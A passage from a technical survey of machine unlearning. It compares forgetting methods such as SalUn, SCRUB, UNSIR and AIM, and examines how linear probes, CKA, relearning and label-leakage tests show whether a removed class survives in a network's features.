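*Learning with Unlearning* (Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang, 2026) masks the teacher's output by deleting the forgotten class's probability and rescaling the rest, like the first step of TREW. The edited network learns to match these rescaled probabilities on retained images only. Vahedifar and colleagues concede that the forgotten class still influences the probabilities the teacher gives to the other classes. Masking also can't be used when the request covers only part of a class, because the label has to stay.

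Before the repair, their method scores every weight by its average squared gradient on the forget set and on the retain set. It freezes the weights that matter only for retention and resets those that matter only for the forget set. Weights that matter for both take a gradient ascent step, but only after the method removes the part that would affect the retain loss:

$$g_\perp = g_f - \frac{g_f\cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r$$

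Here $g_f$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the loss on the forget and retain sets. A small enough step along $g_\perp$ leaves the retain loss unchanged, so there should be less to repair.

The repair then runs in two passes. The first pass trains the frozen and the reset weights, using the masked original network as the teacher. The frozen weights may change only in this pass. The second pass trains the contested weights, using the masked network from the first pass as the teacher. Changing the teacher keeps the second pass from pulling these weights straight back towards the original network.

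Vahedifar and colleagues warn against judging the result by forget accuracy. When they deleted individual CIFAR-100 images, a retrained network classified 69.5% of those images correctly, SalUn 74.9% and their own method 95.6%. By this measure SalUn is far better. They also measured the area under the curve for the U-LiRA attack, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect detection. SalUn scored 89.45 and their method 55.1, so their method did better on this test.

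The 55.1 is hard to reconcile with the accuracies, however. An attacker who guessed "edited" whenever the network classified a deleted image correctly would be right for 95.6% of the cases from the edited network and 30.5% of those from the retrained one, or 63% on average. This rule would have an area of 63, so the reported attack seems not to have used an obvious signal. SalUn's high score still shows that an edit can be detectable even when forget accuracy is close to the reference.

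The method worked poorly on subclasses. On CIFAR-100, it left forget accuracy at 50.0% with a small network and 74.3% with a ResNet-18, compared with about 24% after retraining. Vahedifar and colleagues explain that a subclass depends on almost the same weights as the rest of its class, which leaves very few that the method can safely reset.

### Choosing the target before changing the network

An ordinary repair stage requires retained images, so without them any damage from forgetting may be permanent. *AIM* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) studies this case in multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures. The goal is for the model to stop revealing facts about certain people when shown their photographs.

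AIM first sets a target for the model and then trains the model to reach it. In the first stage, the operator keeps the model's weights fixed and learns a pattern that, when added to a photograph of one of the people to be forgotten, makes the model give answers like "I don't know". In the second, the operator trains the part of the model that processes images until it produces the same features from the original photograph as it did with the pattern added. A constraint keeps the training steps small in directions that matter for other people. The constraint uses gradient statistics saved after the original training, so the operator does not need those people's photographs.

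Lee and colleagues also tried a single-stage version that applied the first stage's three losses directly to the image-processing part under the same constraint. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions after deleting a tenth of the people in a benchmark.

| Model | Deleted people | Other people | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 43.2 | 38.6 | 52.3 |
| Single stage | 32.8 | 29.9 | 19.3 |
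| Two stages | 39.2 | 38.5 | 51.7 |

In the single-stage version, the losses conflicted and the total loss jumped at the start. Training could still correct the outputs for the deleted people, but it had no signal about anyone else, so early damage to the outputs for other people remained. According to Lee and colleagues, a fixed target avoids much of this because the model moves towards one point and stops when the constraint blocks it.

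The two-stage version also forgot less, four points compared with about ten, so a fairer test would stop the single-stage run once it had forgotten the same amount. Still, a loss of 33 points on celebrities is large compared with six more points of forgetting, so the separation probably does help. The size of the benefit is uncertain because all the results come from one random seed.

### Forgetting in order to learn

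Some procedures include forgetting without wanting anything to stay forgotten. Zhou, Vani and colleagues (2022), in *Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, call this pattern forget-and-relearn. They define a forgetting operation by two conditions. Let $N$ be a trained network, $D$ its training data, and $f(N,U)$ the network after the operation, where $U$ stands for any randomness involved. Then:

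1. If $N$ is better than chance, $f(N,U)$ always has a lower training accuracy than $N$.
2. The mutual information $I(f(N,U); D)$ is positive, so the network still holds some information about the data.

The first condition, that training accuracy falls, leaves the network something to relearn. The second, that the network keeps some information about the training data, rules out a complete restart, because fresh random weights contain none. The definition does not specify which information must be removed. For example, subtracting a constant from the network's score for the class "cat" satisfies the definition, since training accuracy falls and the network keeps nearly everything it learned.

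In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues repeatedly reset the later layers of an image classifier and retrained it on the same data. On several small image datasets, this gave higher test accuracy than training for the same total length without resets. Their explanation is that forgetting disproportionately removes undesirable information, while relearning strengthens the features that are useful every time.

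Several of the competition entries also reset layers and then train again, but they use different data for the second stage than forget-and-relearn does. Forget-and-relearn uses the whole training set, so a class that disappears in one round should return in the next. Concept forgetting has to keep the concept out of every later stage, and a reset that works well for one purpose may be useless for the other.

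*Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* (EMNLP 2025) applies selective forgetting before and while a language model learns a new task, because knowledge from its original training can interfere. The model generates examples of knowledge it could give up, and the method estimates which of them are safe to forget and periodically unlearns those during fine-tuning. This improved performance on new tasks. Nobody has asked for the old knowledge to be removed, so success is judged by results on the new task, and some traces of the old knowledge can remain without harm.

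Vahedifar and colleagues combine the two purposes. Their method is meant for networks that learn a series of tasks, and the next task can use the weights it resets. They present this as a way to make room for new learning. In their experiments, however, only 0.06% of the network's weights were used solely for the forget set, and about 90% were already free, so deletion added almost no room.

### Scoring a procedure with several stages

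The main scores should describe the network that comes out of the last stage, because that is the one people will use. In the CLIP experiment, a test before the restoring stage would probably have found that the model recognised no airplanes, since even an average with a tenth of the original weights had a forget accuracy of zero. The final model recognised 8.8% of them. In methods such as SCRUB, a test before the last passes would instead make the method look worse than it is, by exaggerating the damage to the other classes.

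Scores after the earlier stages are still worth reporting because they show where the forgetting happens and whether repair reverses it. In their test of the reminding stage, Zhang and colleagues report two measures of retained performance but no forget accuracy, so it is unclear whether longer repair also reversed the forgetting of airplanes. It would also help to run the repair stage alone, from the original network and for the same number of steps. Song and colleagues' results with retained images alone come close to this control and show that much of the forgetting needs no erasing stage.

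Adding a stage also adds training, so a method may score better simply because it trains for longer. Zhou and colleagues dealt with this by giving the uninterrupted network the same number of training passes. The NeurIPS competition set the same time limit for every entry. By contrast, Song and colleagues' full method takes so long on CIFAR-10 that an operator could run UNSIR 23 times with different settings in the same time and keep the best result.

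Evaluation can require even more computation. The most careful version of the competition's score needs 1,024 retrained networks for each of 20 estimates, or 20,480 in all. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that an operator who had to do anything like this for each request might as well retrain. They hope to reduce the computation per request by evaluating a method once and then reusing it, which is safe only if its performance does not change unexpectedly with a new forget set or dataset. Fanchuan's failure on handwritten characters suggests that this condition may be hard to meet.

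## Testing whether the concept remains inside the network

A network that never outputs "cat" may still compute features that distinguish cats from everything else. To check for such features, researchers examine the feature vector $z$ instead of the final scores. They mainly use four tests, which often give conflicting results.

### Four tests

A linear probe shows whether a simple classifier can still pick out the forgotten class from the features. The tester:

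1. freezes the feature extractor of the edited network;
2. replaces the head with a new one and trains it on images of all classes, including the forgotten class with its correct label;
3. measures the new head's accuracy on the forgotten class and on the other classes.

The nearest-class-centre test needs no training. The tester averages the feature vectors of each class $k$ to get its centre $\mu_k$, then assigns each test image to the class with the nearest centre:

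$$\hat y(x) = \arg\min_k \|g(x) - \mu_k\|$$

The forgotten class passes this test only if its images still form a group of their own.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the features of two networks directly. The tester runs the same images through both and writes the feature vectors as the rows of two matrices, $X$ and $Y$. After subtracting the mean from each column, the tester computes $K = XX^\top$ for the first network and $L = YY^\top$ for the second. Each of these matrices has an entry for every pair of images, which is high when that network represents the two images similarly. The similarity of the two networks is then

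$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}\,L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

The numerator of CKA multiplies matching entries of the two matrices and adds up the products, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. Rotating all the features of one network leaves CKA unchanged, which is useful because separately trained networks can hold the same information in different coordinates.

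For example, suppose each network has one feature, whose values for three images are (1, 2, 3) in one network and (1, 3, 2) in the other. Subtracting the means gives (−1, 0, 1) and (−1, 1, 0), and the CKA is $1^2/(2 \cdot 2) = 0.25$. Without subtracting the means, the CKA would be 0.86, mostly because all the values are positive.

In a relearning test, the tester fine-tunes the edited network on a few correctly labelled images of the forgotten class and counts the epochs until it recognises the class again. A quick recovery suggests that the network had kept much of what it needs to recognise the class.

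### What a probe finds after forgetting

Gao and colleagues applied the first two tests to ResNet-18 networks that had forgotten one CIFAR-10 class. The table shows accuracy on test images of the forgotten class, averaged over the ten classes. The SVD method suppresses the forgotten class's directions in the features and requires no training.

| Network | Own head | Linear probe | Nearest class centre |
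|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98 | 94.02 | 93.99 |
| Retrained reference | 0.00 | 77.35 | 47.06 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 47.67 | 89.71 | 89.63 |
| Random labels | 0.00 | 92.49 | 80.25 |
| SalUn | 0.00 | 92.57 | 93.70 |
| UNSIR | 0.48 | 85.29 | 62.72 |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 74.79 | 55.30 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.00 | 67.09 | 52.00 |
| SVD | 0.00 | 61.80 | 34.54 |

After random labelling, the network's forget accuracy was 0.00%, but a probe reached 92.49% accuracy, close to the 94.02% for the original network. In a run where the network was trained to forget airplanes, forget accuracy dropped to almost zero within the first few training steps, while the probe's accuracy hardly changed.

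The appropriate baseline for the 92.49% is the retrained reference's 77.35%, rather than the 10% expected from guessing. The reference was trained without the class, but a probe on its features can still identify the class well above chance because features that separate nine classes also help to recognise a tenth. Retraining therefore lowers the probe's accuracy by only 16.7 points. Random labelling lowered it by 1.5, about a tenth as much. SCRUB, NegGrad+ and SVD all lowered it below the reference's level, but they also reduced accuracy on the other classes by one to three points.

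The retrained reference can also give odd results. When Gao and colleagues removed single classes from CIFAR-100, the probe reached 85.20% on the retrained networks and 75.00% on the original ones, so an unedited network would pass the test. A possible reason is that training clusters the training images of each included class, while unseen images of those classes scatter more widely, and the new head may assign some of these to the absent class. The averages also cover only five classes, with a standard deviation of nearly 12 points for the original network. When ten classes were removed at once, the probe's accuracy on the reference fell to 60.94%, lower than its accuracy after any of the forgetting methods.

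### How the head and the features come apart

Gao and colleagues explain the gap between the first two columns with neural collapse, a pattern in networks that make almost no errors on their training data. The feature vectors of each class cluster tightly around its centre, the centres spread out at equal angles, and each class's row of weights in the head points towards its centre. After forgetting, the rows for the retained classes still pointed towards their centres, but the row for the forgotten class did not.

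They also prove that this is what gradient ascent combined with training on the retained classes would do if the features stayed fixed. With $\mu_k$ now measured from the average of all the centres, the new weights are

$$w_{cat} = -(1-\gamma)\,\mu_{cat}, \qquad w_i \propto \alpha\,\mu_i + \beta\,\mu_{cat}$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ lie between 0 and 1. The cat row turns to point directly away from the average cat, and the other rows tilt slightly towards it. A cat photograph then gets a label such as "dog", although its features are exactly what they were.

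The proof assumes fixed features, so it shows that forgetting can happen in the head alone. Gao and colleagues confirmed this by training only the head with random labels. Forget accuracy on CIFAR-10 was again 0.00%, and retain accuracy was 93.39%, compared with 92.93% when they trained the whole network. Fine-tuning only the head on the retained classes also brought forget accuracy to zero, while fine-tuning the whole network left it at 47.67%. When only the head is trained, the features are the same as in the original network, so a probe would still reach about 94%.

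Methods that train the whole network can change the features as well as the head. The probe's accuracy fell by 27 points after NegGrad+, so that method must have altered the features considerably. Habbati and colleagues also showed that the mismatch between features and head can arise without any change to the head. They froze the head and the last of the network's four blocks of layers, then trained the earlier layers on random labels. Forget accuracy fell to between 0% and 4% because the features no longer matched the head, but a probe on CIFAR-10 still recovered 96.8% of the class.

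### Whether SalUn's choice of weights matters

In their July 2026 study, Habbati and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether SalUn's mask leads to deeper removal. They applied random labels with SalUn's mask, with a random mask of the same size, and with no mask, keeping everything else the same. They then ran a class-centre test in which an attacker has only five images of the forgotten class.

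On CIFAR-10, the attacker recovered 93.2% of the class with SalUn's mask, 93.9% with a random mask and 93.6% with no mask. It recovered 41.5% from a retrained network and 25.5% from an untrained one with random weights. Probe accuracy differed by at most 0.2 points between the SalUn, random-mask and no-mask versions. A second rule for choosing important weights made no difference either. SalUn's choice of weights therefore does not explain how much of a class survives in the features, at least in this network.

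The selection also depends very little on which class the operator wants to remove. Habbati and colleagues measured the overlap between two masks as the number of weights in both divided by the number in either. Masks for two different classes had an overlap of 0.397 on CIFAR-10, and a mask for a forgotten class had an overlap of 0.395 with one computed from the retained data. Two random masks would have an overlap of 0.333.

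Habbati and colleagues attribute the equal results to gradient concentration. On CIFAR-10, the last two blocks and the head account for about 92% of the squared gradient on the forget set, so any mask acts mainly on those layers. But those layers also contain about 94% of a ResNet-18's weights, so a squared gradient spread evenly across all the weights would give nearly the same figure. The masks probably do all act on the same layers, but mostly because those layers contain most of the weights.

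Habbati and colleagues' test on the earlier layers suggests that which layers are changed matters less than which loss is used. Training on random labels only requires the network to give a different answer, which it can do by changing almost any of its layers, without mixing the forgotten class with the others. They conclude that deeper removal needs a loss that acts directly on the features.

Their results on CIFAR-100 also show that the class-centre test can miss a difference that the probe detects. The test gave 25.5% for both SalUn and the retrained network, while the probe recovered 92.5% after SalUn and 87.4% after retraining.

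### Making the head follow the features

Gao and colleagues' remedy controls the head so that forgetting has to change the features. Before each epoch, the operator computes the centre of each class's features, subtracts the average of the centres, scales each result to length 1, and uses these vectors as the rows of the head. The operator then freezes the head and applies an ordinary forgetting method to the feature extractor. Because the cat row always points towards the cat features, the network can stop recognising cats only if those features move.

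The table shows the results for one CIFAR-10 class. The last column compares the learning rate with the one Gao and colleagues used for the same method with an ordinary head.

| Method | Probe, ordinary head | Probe, class-mean head | Forget accuracy, class-mean head | Retain accuracy, class-mean head | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 92.49 | 85.71 | 80.70 | 94.27 | 20 times higher |
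| SalUn | 92.57 | 84.68 | 78.07 | 94.33 | 20 times higher |
| NegGrad+ | 67.09 | 68.02 | 54.50 | 91.87 | same |
| SCRUB | 74.79 | 60.68 | 33.78 | 92.51 | 50 times higher |
| UNSIR | 85.29 | 31.16 | 12.91 | 91.79 | same |

On this task, random labels and SalUn stay above the retrained reference of 77.35% on the probe even with the remedy, although Gao and colleagues write that it consistently brings the probe well below that reference. Their outputs also still label about four fifths of the forgotten images correctly, so these networks fail even the simplest test. NegGrad+ and SCRUB were already below the reference with an ordinary head.

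The result for UNSIR is impressive because probe accuracy fell from 85.29% to 31.16% with the same learning rate and almost the same retain accuracy. For SCRUB, the much higher learning rate may explain part of the improvement, and a run with an ordinary head at that rate would have helped to settle this. An operator could also delete the forgotten class's row from the finished head, which would bring forget accuracy to zero without affecting the probe.

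### Ten retrained networks as the reference

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, compared edited networks with ten retrained reference networks to allow for differences between training runs. They removed the airplane class from CIFAR-10 and checked their tests on a held-out eleventh retrained network. The table gives each network's mean CKA with the ten references on the forget and retain sets, and its probe accuracy on airplanes. SSD (selective synaptic dampening) shrinks weights that matter much more for the forget set than for other data. POUR-P projects the final features to remove the forgotten class, and POUR-D is a related method that involves training.

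| Network | CKA, forget set | CKA, retain set | Probe on airplanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.580 | 0.916 | 98.20 |
| Retrained | 0.800 | 0.926 | 45.14 |
| SCRUB | 0.517 | 0.819 | 46.02 |
| Amnesiac | 0.087 | 0.786 | 74.68 |
| SSD | 0.603 | 0.897 | 70.24 |
| POUR-P | 0.627 | 0.915 | 83.38 |
| POUR-D | 0.630 | 0.891 | 70.24 |

(Judging by its settings, "Amnesiac" here is relabelling, not the method that subtracts stored updates.)

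All five edited networks had almost zero forget accuracy. Resampling the pairs of retrained networks gave a forget-set CKA range of 0.777 to 0.836, and every edited network fell below it. Yong and colleagues conclude that the usual scores overestimate how well these methods imitate retraining.

A low CKA does not mean that the network still recognises airplanes. SCRUB and Amnesiac are further from the references than the original network is, so they clearly changed the features, but not in the way retraining would. The probe also ranks the methods differently from CKA. SCRUB almost exactly matches the retrained network on the probe but is far from it on CKA, while POUR-P has nearly the best CKA of the edited networks but the worst probe result.

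Subtracting means probably explains much of this disagreement. The CKA on the forget set uses only airplane images, and subtracting their average representation removes information about where airplanes lie relative to the other classes. CKA then compares only how the network arranges airplanes relative to each other. A probe depends mainly on the distance between airplanes and other classes, so a network can do well on one test and badly on the other.

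Yong and colleagues also prove that a network can match a retrained one in every output and still have different features. The head of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 has ten rows, while its feature vectors have 512 entries, so there are at least 502 independent directions that the head ignores. Let $z_0$ be a nonzero vector in one of them, so that $Wz_0 = 0$. Take a retrained network and add $z_0$ to the features of every forgotten image:

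$$W(z + z_0) + b = Wz + b$$

The outputs are unchanged, but anyone who looks at the features can pick out the forgotten images by the added vector $z_0$. The theorem shows that such a network is possible, not that forgetting methods produce one. A probe could easily detect the added vector, but CKA on the forget set would miss it, because $z_0$ is the same for every forgotten image and disappears when the tester subtracts the mean.

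Another of their measures compares the direction in which forgetting moves the average features with the direction in which retraining moves them, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. SCRUB scored 0.925 on airplanes, close to the held-out network's 0.956, but −0.280 on the retained images, where the held-out network scored 0.543. Much of the difference between SCRUB and retraining is therefore in the classes SCRUB was supposed to leave alone, even though it labels them correctly. The directions are comparable here probably because the original and retrained networks all started from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100, which gives them similar coordinates.

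### Relearning from five images

Yong and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks on five airplane images and counted the epochs until the networks recognised 90% of the airplanes in the test set.

| Network | Runs that recovered | Epochs needed | Accuracy on other classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
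| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

Networks treated with SSD or POUR-D relearned airplanes faster than retrained networks did and lost less of their other knowledge, which is good evidence that they had kept something useful. The SCRUB network relearned fastest, but its accuracy on the other classes was zero, so it had presumably begun to answer "airplane" for everything. Relearning time therefore means little without the accuracy on other classes. Gao and colleagues reject relearning time as a measure because the lost performance is so easy to recover.

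The model unlearned with Amnesiac never recovered the airplane class in the relearning test, although a probe trained on its features correctly identified 74.68% of airplanes. The probe trains only a head, using the whole training set, while the relearning test updates all the weights using five images. Failure to relearn under one set of conditions is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone, especially with only three runs.

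### Reusing the features for other tasks

People often reuse a network's feature extractor for a new task, so it matters how well the features work on classes outside the original list. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, removed 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes from a ResNet-50 and tested the features on three other image collections. Their classifier gives each new image the most common label among the five labelled images whose features are most similar to its own.

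On a collection of 200 bird species, accuracy was 43.4% with the original network's features and 36.9% with those of the retrained reference, so removing the classes properly should make the features somewhat worse at recognising birds. Pseudo-labelling, which gives each forgotten image the most probable label among the remaining classes, hardly changed the features and left accuracy at 43.3%. Yet it was one of the best methods by the usual scores, reducing forget accuracy on ImageNet itself to 1.0% while keeping retain accuracy at 79.5%.

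Random labels and SalUn, by contrast, did too much damage. Both reached only 8.0% accuracy on the birds and less than 20% on the retained ImageNet data. Neither method used the retained data in this experiment, which probably explains much of the damage. Every method Kim and colleagues tested left features more similar to the original network's than to the retrained network's.

Similarity to the reference is a poor measure of forgetting because the original network is already so similar to it. Kim and colleagues combine CKA with the accuracy gap on the new tasks into a score whose best value is 1. They give no score for the original network, but their figures imply 0.81, compared with 0.85 for the best forgetting method. They note that if the forgotten classes are chosen at random, many similar classes remain and retraining changes little. They therefore also removed the ImageNet classes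 most similar to those in the new task. As the number of removed classes rose from 100 to 300, the score for pseudo-labelling's predictions stayed high, while the score for its features fell.

### Finding out which class is missing

In the April 2026 paper *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, an attacker who sees only the edited network tries to identify which class the operator removed.

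One group of attacks requires the network's weights and some training images. The attacker freezes the feature extractor, trains new heads on different classes, and compares their weights with those of the edited network's head. Heads trained on the forgotten class tend to resemble the edited head less. But an attacker with labelled images of every class hardly needs this method, because running the images through the network would show which class it fails to recognise.

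The other attacks need no images. For each class, the attacker adjusts a random input to maximize the network's confidence in that class. An attacker with the weights can do this by following the gradient, while one who sees only the output probabilities can use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most successful inputs. If the network's confidence stays unusually low, or is spread over many classes, the attacker concludes that the network has forgotten the class.

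The paper reports success rates near 100% for most of the weight-based attacks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of house numbers, and above 80% for the gradient-based attacks that use no images. It compares these with a baseline of 50% for random guessing. However, it measures success as the share of all classes that the attacker judges correctly. If the network has forgotten one class in ten, an attacker who always says no class was forgotten is right 90% of the time. Rates near 100% are therefore convincing, but a rate of 80% could be lower than this attacker's.

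The weight comparison also clearly separated the forgotten class for retraining, which was one of the five targets. Matching a retrained network does not hide which class is missing, because the retrained network never predicts that class. Some of the results need caution, because the retrained networks for handwritten digits still classified 28.30% of the forgotten digits correctly, which should hardly happen if those digits were never in the training data.

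### How much removal is enough

If a company keeps the network on its own server and returns only labels, removing the concept from the network's predictions may well be enough. Yong and colleagues accept that output tests are still useful here, but point out that an auditor checking a deletion request may have access to the weights.

Releasing the weights makes the features available to everyone. Even then, a high probe score may overstate the danger, because the probe learns from many labelled images of the forgotten class, and an attacker who had those images could train another classifier. Tests with a few images are closer to a realistic threat, and on CIFAR-10 they show a larger difference between unlearned and retrained models. With five images, Habbati and colleagues' attacker recovered 93% of a class after random labelling and 41.5% after retraining. With a full probe, the figures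 were 98.0% for SalUn and 91.8% for retraining.

Later fine-tuning can bring back a forgotten concept even if the weights stay private. Gao and colleagues cite work on image generators in which fine-tuning on seemingly unrelated images restored erased content. A classifier is less likely to relearn the old label by accident, because the new data would normally have to include that label, although five images were enough in the relearning test.

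The harder disagreement is about what counts as successful forgetting. Yong and colleagues want the features to resemble those of a retrained network, so a method can fail by removing too much. Gao and colleagues want as little of the class as possible to remain, and regard a result below the retrained reference as an improvement. Their best result, UNSIR with a class-mean head, scores 31.16% on the probe and would fail Yong and colleagues' standard badly.

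Retraining is the better standard for someone who wants the influence of their data removed, but it is too weak for someone who wants to be unrecognisable. A network that tells faces apart well will also separate many faces it was not trained on, so preventing this would probably damage features needed to recognise everyone else. UNSIR's result suggests that the damage can be small with ten very different classes, but nobody has shown the same for thousands of similar faces.

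Whichever standard applies, the retrained network used as a reference must come from the same experiment. Probes on retrained CIFAR-10 networks scored 77.35% in Gao and colleagues' study, 45.14% in Yong and colleagues' and 91.8% in Habbati and colleagues', because the networks, probes and choice of images differed. A score of 75% could therefore be a success in one study and a failure in another. Yong and colleagues trained their ten reference networks in about an hour on one processor, but Kim and colleagues needed more than three days to retrain a single ImageNet network, so ten would have taken more than 30 days.
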